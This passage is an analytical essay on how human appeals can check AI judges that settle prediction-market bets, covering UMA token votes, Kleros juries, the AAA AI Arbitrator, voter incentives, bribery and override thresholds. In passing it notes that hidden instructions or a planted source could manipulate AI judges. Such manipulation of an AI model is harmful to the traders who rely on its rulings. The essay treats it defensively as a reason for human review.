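UMA lets anyone who has staked tokens vote, instead of drawing voters for each case. On Polymarket, a decision takes three to four days, including the debate. Open voting lets many people with different knowledge contribute, but voters don't have to understand the subject. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom.

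A lopsided result doesn't necessarily mean many people agreed. The Block reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported No in the vote on whether Strategy had sold bitcoin. That percentage counts tokens, so a few large holders could account for much of it.

A Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. According to Gensyn, one holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens forced a Yes without any evidence of a deal, which settled $7 million in bets. If a simple majority decides, someone with 25% of the tokens can outvote everybody else whenever fewer than a third of the remaining tokens are used to vote. Voters may also have bets on the outcome. Barron's (2026) found voters with such bets in 36 of 50 sampled votes.

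### An arbitrator who approves every draft

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, has people review every case its AI handles. It introduced the service in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (3 November 2025). Only two-party construction disputes without live witnesses qualify, and both parties have to opt in.

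The parties first check the AI's summaries of their claims and evidence. The AI then analyses the main issues, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis and can give feedback. Finally, the AI drafts an award. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and the award takes effect only when the arbitrator signs it. The parties never see the draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*.

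This review can catch mistakes that neither party would have noticed or paid to contest, but it is far too expensive for most prediction markets. A claim costs $2,500, about six times the $400 that Ana and Ben have at stake, and a counterclaim costs another $2,500. The review is also slow, because if both sides use all the time they have, 40 business days pass before they comment on the AI's summaries, and the award is due within five business days after that stage ends. The American Arbitration Association claims in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that early tests were 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but these are its own figures for its own product.

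A designer could use arbitrators only for appeals in very large markets, where their fee would be trivial. Unlike anonymous token holders, arbitrators have to disclose any financial or personal interest in the outcome and can be replaced if a party objects to them for bias.

The arbitrators' independence from the AI is harder to judge. The AI selects the arbitrator from the association's roster, and some arbitrators helped to develop it. Pipkin, in *From Skeptic to Steward*, describes testing the system during 2025 and coming to trust it as the developers acted on the group's feedback. Someone with this experience may know where the AI tends to err, but may also check it less carefully.

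A contributor to the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* acknowledges the worry that arbitrators will simply approve the draft, but prefers to believe they will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. They may be, but their vigilance could fade once the work becomes routine. The most useful evidence would be how often arbitrators change the result in the draft, but the association's launch announcement, rules and published answers to questions don't include that figure.

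### Comparing the five bodies

| Appeal body | Independence from the AI judge | Knowledge | Speed | Cost | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI validators (GenLayer) | Low if they share models or sources | What the models know or find online | No wait for people | Computing, which grows each round | One planted source fools many models |
| Named council (Truemarkets) | High if members do their own work | Experience with the platform's markets | Quick, plus 12 hours for a further challenge | Pay for a few members | Bribes or pressure on known people |
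| Drawn jurors (Kleros, Zeitgeist) | High if jurors do their own work | Self-selected, with no check of expertise | Set voting periods, repeated on appeal | Pay for a jury that grows each round | Buying stake in a small pool |
| All token holders (UMA) | High if voters do their own work | Wide but uneven | Three to four days, including debate | Many people's time | Buying tokens when turnout is low |
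| Professional arbitrator (American Arbitration Association) | Moderate, since the AI drafts the award | Legal and industry experience | Weeks | $2,500 per claim | Influence over one person |

For the bridge market, a randomly drawn panel seems the best choice. Voters need no special expertise to decide whether buses are traffic, and an arbitrator would cost more than the shares are worth. A market with $50 million at stake could afford a specialist council or an arbitrator. Bribery would be a greater concern there, and any panel should be larger because someone with a big position could cheaply bribe three jurors.

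### What people add, and when they add nothing

People can visit the bridge or phone the city, which the models can't. People's mistakes also tend to be less alike than those of AI models, and a hidden instruction that manipulates an LLM will probably look odd to a person who reads it. They may have a better sense of what ordinary traders understood by "traffic" when they bought their shares.

Accountability is another reason to use people. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* argues that AI lacks a human arbitrator's professional responsibility. This is a good argument for using a named arbitrator or council, whom a party can identify and the operator can dismiss. It is much weaker for using an anonymous voter, whose reputation isn't at risk even if their stake is.

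The appeal loses all these benefits if the voters paste the case into a chatbot and copy its answer. Suppose Lex is wrong and nine people vote on the appeal. If all nine judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, a majority will correct Lex about 98% of the time. But suppose some of them copy a chatbot that repeats Lex's mistake. With two such voters, the chance of a correction falls to about 85%. With four, the other five all have to be right, which happens 33% of the time. With five, the majority always upholds Lex's mistake.

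Voters are strongly tempted to ask a chatbot because a careful review takes time and a chatbot answers in seconds. If the system pays voters for agreeing with the majority, a voter who expects others to use the same chatbot also has a financial reason to follow it. A ban on chatbots would be almost impossible to enforce. Asking voters to name the passage that decided the case would help a little, but a chatbot can supply that too.

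### What the voters should receive

Voters need the market's full rule, both sides' arguments and the original documents. They shouldn't rely on the AI's summary of the evidence alone, because if Lex overlooked the sentence about buses, its summary will probably omit it too. The American Arbitration Association reduces this risk by letting the parties correct the summaries. But its rules limit both the AI and the arbitrator to what the parties submitted, so the arbitrator can correct a misreading but can't ask the city for more information. Voters on a prediction market should be free to look for more evidence.

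The parties also need time to add evidence on appeal. A contributor to the Proof of Humanity forum complains that in Kleros, voting starts as soon as both sides have funded an appeal. The contributor quotes a court policy under which jurors must disregard evidence that arrived after the first round's deadline and wasn't readily available to the public. The policy is meant to treat jurors who vote at different times fairly. In Rain it would be unfair to Ana, who may not have been able to send Lex anything, so her photograph of buses crossing the bridge would come too late. A short evidence period before the appeal vote would be fair to both Ana and the jurors.

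It is less obvious when voters should see the AI's reasons. Someone who reads a confident explanation first may only check it for obvious mistakes instead of working through the case. But the reasons may also point to a detail that the voters missed. A designer could get both benefits with two votes:

1. Voters receive the rule, arguments and evidence, and cast a secret first vote.
2. The system shows them the AI's reasons.
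3. They confirm or change their vote, and the second vote counts.

The operator can then compare the two votes to see how much the AI influences people. But the procedure takes longer, and it can't keep the ruling secret, since voters know that Ana is appealing because she lost. The reasons won't stay secret either if Lex publishes them to help her decide whether to appeal. The system could send the reasons only to the parties until the first vote closes, although a party might still quote them.

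### Whether the decision counts as arbitration

Rain's contract will pay Ana regardless of what a court thinks of the vote. But if Ben sues, or if the winner has to collect money held outside the contract, it matters whether the decision counts as an arbitral award. The 1958 New York Convention lets a winner enforce such an award in more than 170 jurisdictions, and Kleros maintains that its process can qualify as legally binding arbitration.

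Kleros and UMA reward people who vote with the majority, on the theory that the truth is a focal point, the answer each voter expects the others to choose. *Guessing Is Not Judging* (Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel, June 2026) argues that parties would usually settle if the right answer were obvious, so a disputed case may have no focal point. If there is one, it may be a shared prejudice or misreading, and voters who expect others to follow it earn money by doing the same.

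Their main objection, which would apply even if the votes were always correct, is that Kleros jurors are paid to predict what other jurors will choose instead of having to look for the best-justified answer, as an arbitrator does. Arbitrators also deliberate or explain their reasons, whereas these systems only count votes.

Sharma's defence of Kleros responds to a critique from September 2022, not to the Oxford article, but it addresses many of the same issues. According to Sharma, jurors weigh evidence under a written policy, and those who vote carelessly lose money on average. They can publish their analyses, debate cases on Telegram and appeal a result they think is wrong. Judges and arbitrators have financial incentives too, such as an arbitrator's interest in pleasing a client who might return. Sharma adds that nobody has to use Kleros, and that critics haven't shown its verdicts to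 be less fair. Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos also defend Kleros in *Decentralised Justice* (2026), as a complementary model of justice.

The Telegram debates partly answer the complaint about deliberation, but they are optional, and jurors are still paid for matching the majority. Asking for evidence of unfair verdicts also misses the main objection, which is about how jurors decide. Still, the difference between guessing the majority's vote and judging the case may be smaller in practice than Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel suggest, because a juror who expects the others to study the evidence has to study it too. Paying jurors a flat fee and requiring them to give reasons would remove much of the objection, though a flat fee gives them less incentive to work hard.

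Letting jurors discuss the case makes a jury more like an arbitral tribunal, but it also makes their votes less independent, which weakens the jury theorem's case for a large panel. Jurors could vote alone first, then discuss the case before a final vote.

Even a careful vote may fail the Convention's formal requirements. Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* explains that an award needs a legal home in a member state and a written agreement to arbitrate. Pseudonymous jurors on a blockchain have no obvious legal home unless the contract names one. A court may also refuse to enforce an award if a party had no chance to present its case.

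The designer can add a human arbitrator to turn the vote into a formal award. In May 2021, a Mexican court enforced an award in which an arbitrator had adopted Kleros jurors' ruling. The arbitrator had apparently done so without much scrutiny. The Wolters Kluwer article recommends that the arbitrator check the fairness of the procedure and the substance of the ruling before signing.

This step costs money and lets the loser ask a court to annul the result. Allowing annulment may be good for the system's reputation. In 1985, Belgium abolished annulment for arbitrations in which no party had a relevant link to the country. Most businesses disliked losing that protection, and Belgium repealed the change in 1998.

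The American Arbitration Association's rules provide for US courts to enter judgment on its awards. In May 2026, however, the contributor who hoped for vigilant arbitrators still considered it an open question whether courts would enforce awards made with the AI. The rules cover only two-party disputes, so they would need major changes to fit a prediction market. A ruling on the bridge affects everyone who holds shares, so every trader would have to agree to the arbitration terms before buying.

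## Paying human voters to judge the facts

The human oracles who hear Ana's appeal have to read a city notice, look at photographs and decide what "traffic" means. Few people will do that carefully without pay. A flat fee would attract voters, but someone who picked an answer at random would earn as much as someone who studied the evidence. Kleros and UMA therefore pay voters for siding with the majority and penalise those who don't.

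### Why systems pay for agreement

A contract that relies on a vote has no independent way to check the right answer, so it can't reward accuracy directly and instead rewards voters for matching the majority. Designers hope that an honest reading of the evidence is the easiest way for voters to do that.

The idea comes from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. Hochgürtel illustrates it with two people who will each get $1,000 if they meet in New York tomorrow without talking beforehand. Many would go to Times Square at noon because they expect the other person to think of it too. In a disputed market, the truth is supposed to be the answer that each voter expects the others to choose.

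Paying voters to side with the majority encourages them to study the case when they expect each other to do the same. In the earlier panel, nine independent voters are each right 80% of the time, and their majority is right about 98% of the time. A tenth voter who studies the case with the same accuracy will match that majority about 79% of the time (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02), while one who guesses will match it half the time. If a voter earns *R* for siding with the majority and loses *S* otherwise, studying the case raises her expected earnings by about 0.29 × (*R* + *S*) compared with guessing. At the earlier estimate of $6.50 per review, *R* + *S* must exceed about $23 to cover the cost of studying.

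The same payments would support much worse habits, such as always picking the first option on the screen. If all voters expected the others to do this, doing the same would earn *R* every time, and reading the evidence would earn nothing extra. Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel call a shared but mistaken answer of this kind a "phony" focal point. They also doubt that a common sense of fairness can guide voters when the facts are unclear, because people often disagree about fairness too. Someone who bought Yes on the bridge may find it unfair to ignore the buses, while someone who bought No may find it unfair to count a road they can't drive on.

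### How a published ruling changes the vote

The AI's ruling is an obvious candidate for an appeal panel's focal point, because every voter has seen it and knows that the others have too.

Suppose a voter reads the bridge file and concludes that Lex is probably wrong. She also thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will uphold the ruling. Upholding pays her 0.7*R* − 0.3*S* on average, and overturning pays 0.3*R* − 0.7*S*. She is better off by 0.4 × (*R* + *S*) if she upholds, so she votes against her own reading. If the chance of the majority upholding is *q*, the advantage of upholding is

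(2*q* − 1) × (*R* + *S*),

which is positive whenever *q* is above one half, regardless of the size of the payments.

Paying more makes this worse. Dissent costs her $8 on average when *R* and *S* are both $10, and $16 when both are $20. If she would give up $10 to vote honestly, she overturns at the lower amounts and upholds at the higher ones.

A few voters like her can change the result. If six out of nine think Lex is wrong, an honest vote overturns the ruling 6–3. If two of those six instead vote as they expect the others to, the ruling stands 5–4. Their expectation then looks justified, and the next panel sees one more upheld ruling on the record.

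Voters can also copy Lex's ruling instead of reading the file. Without a ruling, a voter who skips the file can only guess. If Lex is right in 60% of appealed cases and nine others study the evidence, copying matches their majority about 60% of the time. A review then pays only if *R* + *S* exceeds about $34, instead of $23. If Lex is right as often as the voter is, or if she expects the others to copy too, studying earns her nothing extra.

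This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and real voters may care more about being right than the model assumes, or may misjudge each other. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) provides some evidence from a $12 million Polymarket contract on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that the two had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March, a voter with roughly 10% of the UMA vote announced on Discord that they were voting Yes. The odds of Yes climbed as high as 96.5%, although there was no fresh news. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to No.

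Both swings fit the theory, since neither announcement contained any news of a phone call. But Polymarket had written the question, so voters may have switched because they accepted its interpretation, which is a legitimate reason. An AI judge would have less authority over the question's meaning, though its ruling would be just as public. An experiment could separate the motives by showing the same ruling to two panels, one paid a flat fee and one whose pay depends on matching the majority.

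### Paying for something other than agreement

An operator could pay voters a flat fee, mix in test cases with known answers, and dismiss voters who often get those wrong. This rewards accuracy directly, but voters can easily look up disputes on a public market, so the operator would have to invent convincing cases and pay people to review them.

Researchers have also developed "peer prediction", which scores a voter's answer by its statistical relation to the other answers instead of by whether it agrees with them. In one version, voters also estimate how the others will vote, and the system rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the voters predicted. If the panel expected 30% to overturn Lex and 45% did, those who voted to overturn would earn a bonus even though they lost. The voter who doubts Lex could then follow her own reading. Gensyn warns that the guarantees of peer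 prediction are fragile. They depend on people answering at the same time without communicating, and the models don't account for manipulation. UMA's voters debate their cases on Discord, so they would not meet the requirement to answer without communicating.

A third possibility is to give the AI a vote. Chainlink's *Nomos* describes a hackathon prototype that draws human judges at random and relies on their online reputation instead of a stake. In one mode, GPT-4o writes a recommendation with a confidence score that the judges can read before they vote, which recreates the focal point. In another, the AI casts a sealed vote alongside the judges, so they can't copy it. Rain couldn't add a sealed AI vote to its appeals without changing the earlier step, because Lex publishes its ruling before the human oracles vote.

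### What UMA's voters earn

According to *DVM 2.0*, UMA's description of its voting system, people who stake tokens earn a share of newly issued tokens however they vote. They lose 0.1% of their stake each time they miss a vote or choose a losing answer. Those tokens go to the voters who chose the winning answer, in proportion to their stakes.

A voter with 10,000 tokens holds $5,100 worth at the price of 51 cents that Devor gives for May 2026. A wrong vote costs her 10 tokens, or $5.10. If a tenth of the stake is on the wrong side, voting with the majority earns her about 1.1 tokens, or 57 cents. Even a review that turned a certain loss into a certain win would be worth only $5.67 to her, less than the $6.50 it costs. A voter with a million tokens has a hundred times as much at stake, so she has good reason to read the file or find out how the others will vote.

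The reward for staking is much larger, at 20.7% a year according to Lee in *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*. Lee proposes cutting it to 15.1%, because an earlier cut hadn't driven voters away. UMA originally set the penalty so that a voter who missed every vote would roughly break even over a year. The penalty is 0.1% of stake per missed vote, so a 20.7% reward offsets about 207 missed votes. Polymarket alone accounted for 354 votes in March 2026, according to Devor, so a voter who missed them all would have lost about 30% of her stake in a month. Voting on them all, at 13 minutes each, would have taken her 77 hours.

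In a comment on Lee's proposal, one voter complained that the penalty for missing a vote was unreasonably high. Lee replied that UMA had chosen to make missing a vote costly rather than make voting lucrative, but Lee was open to a lower penalty now that votes are so frequent. The penalty probably keeps turnout up, but it also gives people with little time a strong reason to vote on cases they haven't read.

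Voters can instead follow someone else's lead. UMA.rocks, a startup, lets holders pool their tokens and leave the voting to a committee. It cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes, and Mint reports that some traders treat its vote as a sign of how UMA as a whole will rule. When voters' pay depends on siding with the majority, they have a reason to follow the committee even if it is wrong.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

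Suppose nine voters hear the bridge appeal, *R* and *S* are both $10, and Ben wants them to uphold Lex's ruling for No. A voter who expects the others to overturn it gives up $10 and loses another $10 by siding with Ben, so he has to offer her slightly more than $20. Five votes would cost him just over $100, and his shares would pay $400.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a cheaper method in 2015, known as the "P + epsilon" attack. The briber promises to pay only those who vote his way and lose. The payment makes up for the penalty and the missed reward (the "P") and adds a little extra (the "epsilon"). If Ben offers $21 on these terms, the voter faces the following payoffs:

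| Her vote | Majority upholds | Majority overturns |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold | $10 | −$10 + $21 = $11 |
| Overturn | −$10 | $10 |

Upholding pays more unless the other eight voters split evenly, in which case either vote pays $10. If all nine voters reason this way, they uphold the ruling and Ben owes them nothing. He only needs to put enough money in a smart contract to make his promise believable. If the attack fails, at most four of the nine voted his way, so he loses no more than $84.

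The attack relies on voters caring only about these payments. Voters who refuse on principle can defeat it, as can large token holders who fear that a corrupt ruling would lower the price of their tokens. The voters could also agree that four of them will take the bribe while five overturn the ruling, so that Ben pays and still loses. But each of the five would earn $10 if she alone switched sides, and would lose $10 if one of the others switched instead, so the agreement might not hold.

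A flat fee doesn't solve this problem. If voters lose nothing by being in the minority, Ben could tempt them by promising one dollar instead of 21. Majority-based pay at least forces a briber to cover *R* + *S*. But the same sum pushes honest voters to conform, so raising it to deter bribery also makes it more expensive to disagree with the AI.

### Secret votes, random selection and later panels

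UMA makes bribery harder by keeping votes secret while voting is open. Each voter first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of her choice combined with a random number. After the deadline, she publishes the choice and the number, and the contract checks that they match the fingerprint. Kleros also hides votes until voting ends. A briber therefore can't check before voting ends whether the people he paid voted as agreed.

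This doesn't prevent voters from announcing their choices, as the large holder did in the market on Trump and Xi. The votes also become public later, so a bribery contract can read them and pay out automatically. Permanent secrecy would stop that because voters couldn't prove how they voted. However, it is hard to combine with paying voters for siding with the majority. If a voter's account receives a reward after the case, everybody can see that she voted with the majority.

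Random selection makes the voters harder to identify in advance. *ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets*, a proposal on the Ethereum Research forum, lists predictable groups of voters among the main weaknesses of existing oracles. But Ben can publish a P + epsilon offer without knowing who the voters are, since anyone the system selects can claim the money.

A larger panel on appeal can make such an offer expensive. Suppose the final round decides every juror's gain or loss, as in Kleros, and the panels have Zeitgeist's sizes of 31, 63, 127 and 255, with one vote per juror. With only the first panel, Ben would owe at most 15 jurors $21 each, or $315. With all four, every juror in the first three rounds might accept his offer before the last round overturns the result. He would then owe $21 each to those 221 jurors and up to 127 on the last panel, or at most $7,308.

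The early jurors still have a reason to take the bribe, because it pays them whichever side wins in the end. The later panels help because Ben can no longer be confident that he won't have to pay. But they also require three funded appeals, and nobody would fund those for the bridge market.

### Rain's panel stops growing

The amount a briber has to spend depends on the number of voters as well as their pay. Rain sets the size of its panel by adding the resolver's share of the market, divided by 10, to a base number. The panel must have at least one more voter than there are outcomes, and no more than 100 voters.

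The resolver's share is 0.1% by default. If the formula counts it in dollars, the panel gains one voter for every $10,000 in the market. A $1 million market has a resolver's share of $1,000, which gives 100 voters before adding the base number. The panel therefore stops growing when the market reaches about $1 million. The table assumes a base of three because Rain's architecture documentation doesn't give the actual number.

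| Money in the market | Resolver's share | Voters | Market money per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20 | 5 | $4,000 |
| $100,000 | $100 | 13 | $7,700 |
| $1 million | $1,000 | 100 | $10,000 |
| $10 million | $10,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| $100 million | $100,000 | 100 | $1 million |

If *R* and *S* are $10 each, bribing 51 of the 100 voters costs a little over $1,000, whether the market holds $1 million or $100 million. Keeping the ratio at $10,000 of market value per voter would require 10,000 voters for the $100 million market. It could afford the roughly $65,000 their reviews would cost, but finding that many careful voters within three days seems unrealistic. Rain could instead increase the pay and penalties with the size of the market, but this would put more pressure on voters to conform. It could also add a second, larger panel for the few markets that reach the cap.

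Rain's architecture documentation leaves the voting contract and the rewards to the oracle factory, the outside program that Ana's appeal calls on. It doesn't specify who may vote, whether voters stake anything, whether their votes are secret or whether their pay depends on voting with the majority. These details matter more to Ana than the number of voters, because if one person can register many accounts, a panel of 100 may contain far fewer than 100 people.

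Voters' pay may come from a fixed oracle fee, which the market's creator provides when opening the market. If that fee doesn't grow with the panel, each voter on a larger panel will earn less. For example, $100 would give five voters $20 each but 100 voters only $1 each, which is too little to motivate most people to study a case. Rain could avoid this by setting the fee per voter.

### The minerals deal and the suit

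In UMA, a large holder has swung one vote, and another vote followed an earlier ruling. The large holder's case was the Ukraine minerals market, where Gensyn blames one holder with more than 25% of the tokens for the unfounded Yes. Ethernal, a blockchain software company, describes what appears to be the same vote in more detail. Ethernal says an account called BornTooLate.eth acquired about 1.3 million UMA tokens, and three coordinated accounts together cast 5 million votes, roughly 25% of the total. The two descriptions are consistent if one person controlled all three accounts.

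A quarter of the votes couldn't have decided the result alone. UMA counts agreement as a share of all staked tokens and required half at the time, so other voters with about as many tokens must also have chosen Yes. Some may have believed it was right. But if a quarter of the votes are certain to go to Yes, it needs only a third of the rest to reach half, and a voter who knows this has a financial reason to join. The published figures can't show how many voted Yes for that reason.

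The ETH-staked proposal argues that an attack on UMA becomes profitable when more than $7 million in bets depends on a token whose total market value is only $50 million. It recommends that voters stake ether, Ethereum's much more valuable currency. This would make a large share of the vote more expensive to buy. But UMA's holders have a reason to protect its reputation, because their tokens could become worthless if traders stopped trusting the votes. One bad ruling wouldn't affect the price of ether much, so a system that used it would need penalties far above 0.1% to make up for the weaker incentive.

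The other case was a dispute over the meaning of "suit". Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. News outlets published pictures of him in formal attire, and the first answer was Yes. According to Gensyn, UMA's voters then changed it to No, arguing that a similar outfit had once been ruled "not a suit". Gensyn puts the market's volume at more than $240 million, while The Defiant (2026) gives $237 million.

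Here the earlier ruling could have been the focal point. A voter who thought the outfit was plainly a suit might still have voted No to avoid the penalty, expecting the others to follow precedent. But following precedent can also be legitimate, since traders may have relied on it when they bought their shares. Because both motives lead to the same vote, the result doesn't show which one decided it. The minerals market is better evidence of a failure, because no reasonable definition of "deal" made Yes correct.

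### Voters with bets on the outcome

A Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of UMA votes, published in May 2026 and also carried by Mint, linked at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. Gensyn cites the Journal for a slightly different count, in which nine wallets controlled nearly half of the voting power.

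Gensyn adds that those nine wallets were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they took part in. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than it seems, because holders with nearly half of the votes usually decide the outcome and would have a similar record even if they judged every case honestly.

The share of disputes with a conflicted voter is uncertain. Devor, writing for Barron's, found one in 36 of the 50 disputes he sampled, or 72%, while the Journal's figure was one in five. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Devor's sample covers only four months, and the two analyses may have linked accounts differently. Both could miss voters who trade from a wallet that nobody has connected to them.

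In every case Devor examined, these voters supported the side they had bet on. A corrupt voter would do this, but an honest one who concluded that the answer was Yes might also buy Yes shares and vote Yes. A UMA.rocks committee member known as Scout makes this argument in Mint's article. Scout admits to betting on disputes while helping to decide them, and claims that voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on research.

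Scout has a point about effort, since UMA pays small holders barely enough to cover their time. But a bet rewards research only until the voter has placed it. A voter who bought No last month wants No to win, even if today's news points to Yes. Bets made before the decisive evidence appeared are therefore more worrying than those made afterwards. UMA.rocks dismissed Scout in late April over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which Scout denies.

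Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicted votes didn't change any outcome and were "meaningless to the final resolution". This is a good answer if it refers only to the number of tokens, but it leaves out the influence a large holder can have on other voters by announcing a choice. James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a small number of traders who had lost money.

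The penalties can be too small to deter a voter with a large bet, although Polymarket argues that they give voters a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. At a penalty of 0.1%, someone with a million tokens risks about $510 on a vote. If those tokens raise the chance of a win by five percentage points, a bet that pays more than about $10,200 is worth the risk. UMA's rules also penalise voters who disagree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong, so those who correctly answered No on the minerals deal lost part of their stake.

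### What has changed since

In April 2025, shortly after the minerals vote, a post on UMA's forum proposed raising the threshold for agreement to 65% of staked tokens, which is now the rule. The higher threshold makes it harder for a single holder to force a result. In July, another post there called for penalties over the suit market, accusing voters of coordinating in bad faith to answer "too early" after the deadline had passed.

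Outcome reporting was later restricted to approved addresses, but the disputes that remain still go to the same token holders. According to The Block, the first list had 37 addresses, including those of employees of Risk Labs and Polymarket, and anyone could still dispute a report.

No proposal title on UMA's forum up to August 2026 suggests barring voters who hold bets. Such a ban would be difficult to enforce, since a trader can vote from one wallet and bet from another. It could still be useful if voters had to declare their bets and would lose a large part of their stake for hiding one. Some would hide bets undetected, but this would have been difficult for the 60% of voters whom the Journal could link to trading accounts.

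Polymarket has sometimes intervened. It once refunded traders after concluding that UMA's voters had got a market wrong, and its newer US platform doesn't use UMA. Kalshi, its main rival, decides every outcome itself, so its traders have to trust the company rather than anonymous voters.

Polymarket may also come to depend less on UMA's voters. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) describes new contracts that can take outcomes from UMA, Chainlink or other sources. Polymarket tentatively plans to use them for new markets from 2 November. A data feed could then settle a question about the price of bitcoin without a vote, but it couldn't settle a question that requires judgment, such as whether Zelensky's jacket was a suit.

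## Setting the majority needed to overturn the AI

The overturn threshold, α, is the share of the vote needed to reverse the AI's ruling on appeal. The contract's designer can require a simple majority or a supermajority, such as two-thirds or 95%.

Suppose 1,000 tokens vote on the bridge market, and Lex's ruling of No is correct. Under a simple majority, Ana can reverse it if she controls 501 tokens. With a 95% threshold, she needs 950. But if the ruling is wrong, Ben can keep it in place under the 95% threshold with 51 tokens, even if everyone else votes to overturn it. A high threshold protects the AI's rulings whether or not they are right, so it makes sense only if the AI is usually right.

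### A ruling that doesn't depend on the bets

Gensyn has a model of this trade-off that gives an exact threshold. It requires the AI's answer to be credibly neutral, which means that the answer may depend on the truth and on what is happening in the world, but not on who has bet what. Let *Y* be the true answer, *Ŷ* the AI's answer, *W* the state of the world (including the news) and *θ* the bets. The AI is credibly neutral if

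Pr(*Ŷ* | *Y*, *W*, *θ*) = Pr(*Ŷ* | *Y*, *W*)

for every possible *θ*. If Ben doubles his bet on No and nothing else changes, Lex must be exactly as likely to rule No as before.

A neutral answer can still be useless. Gensyn gives the example of a potato, which isn't swayed by anyone's bet but can't predict rain. The model must therefore also include the AI's error rate, ε.

Using a fixed model and prompt makes an LLM nearly neutral, but Rain's judge is less neutral because it reads evidence from the parties. Ben looked for the city's notice because he had money on No, so his bet indirectly affected what Lex read.

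### Balancing two attacks

In the model, an attacker wants the wrong outcome and controls part of the vote. Everybody else votes for the truth. What the attacker has to do depends on the AI's ruling:

- If the ruling is right, which has probability 1 − ε, the attacker has to overturn it and needs at least α of the vote.
- If the ruling is wrong, which has probability ε, the attacker only has to stop the others from correcting it and needs just over 1 − α.

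Gensyn measures how easy an attack is by the share of the vote that the attacker can do without. That is 1 − α for overturning a correct ruling and α for protecting a wrong one. Multiplying each by its probability and taking the larger result gives the system's vulnerability:

δ = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}.

Raising α shrinks the first term and increases the second, so the larger of the two is lowest where they are equal:

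(1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα

1 − ε − α + εα = εα

α = 1 − ε.

At this threshold, the vulnerability is ε(1 − ε). The table shows this vulnerability for three error rates. The last is how often the majority was wrong when three models split two to one in the earlier test.

| Error rate (ε) | Best threshold (α) | Vulnerability at that threshold | Vulnerability under a simple majority | Vote needed to protect a wrong ruling |
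|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.475 | Just over 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.45 | Just over 10% |
| 42% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.29 | Just over 42% |

The best threshold cuts the vulnerability by a factor of ten when the AI is accurate, but barely improves on a simple majority when the AI is wrong 42% of the time.

The vulnerability is a probability multiplied by a share of the vote. It leaves out whether anyone wants to attack, owns enough tokens or would make a profit, so it is not the chance that traders lose money. Gensyn describes the 0.0475 as "under 5% worst-case exposure", which is easy to misread as a probability.

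The result changes if people with bets can influence the AI's answer, because the designer can no longer treat ε as fixed. The vulnerability is 1 − α if the AI is always right, and α if an attacker can make it always wrong. The designer has to plan for the larger of these, so without neutrality no threshold does better than a simple majority (α = 1/2), which gives a vulnerability of one half.

Gensyn has a commercial interest in this argument. It runs a market platform that settles bets with AI, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. Its backers include a16z crypto, which also wants AI judges to be "credibly neutral". Anyone can check the algebra, so the commercial interest is mainly a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

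### The size of the attacker

Whether a 95% threshold is safer than a simple majority depends on how much of the vote attackers are likely to hold. The next table keeps Gensyn's assumptions, sets ε at 5%, and shows the chance of a wrong outcome when an attacker with a given share of the vote always pushes for one.

| Attacker's share of the vote | Simple majority | 65% threshold | 95% threshold |
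|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Under a simple majority rule, no one can control an appeal alone unless they hold more than half of the vote, in which case they control every appeal. The 95% threshold limits the damage a very large holder can do, but it lets someone with 6% of the vote keep every wrong ruling in place.

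Compared with a simple majority, the 95% threshold causes a wrong outcome in an additional 5% of cases when the attacker holds between 5% and 50% of the vote, but prevents a wrong outcome in 95% of cases when the attacker holds between 50% and 95%. The higher threshold is therefore better if there is more than one attacker in the upper range for every 19 in the lower range.

In a system like UMA's, a simple majority offers no protection if the largest holders collude, because the top 13 wallets control more than 65% of the votes, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets. If they act separately, the more common danger is a single holder with 10% or 25% of the votes. A 95% threshold makes that holder much more powerful, since anyone with more than 5% can stop the AI from being overturned.

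### Appeals select the AI's mistakes

Lex's error rate is higher among appealed rulings than among all rulings, because people are more likely to appeal a ruling when it is wrong. A designer who knows that Lex is wrong in 5% of all rulings might set the threshold at 95%, but voters see only the appealed ones. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) treats this tendency to appeal wrong rulings as the main benefit of appeals in ordinary courts. Losing parties know something about which decisions were mistaken, so a higher court can correct errors cheaply by hearing only some cases.

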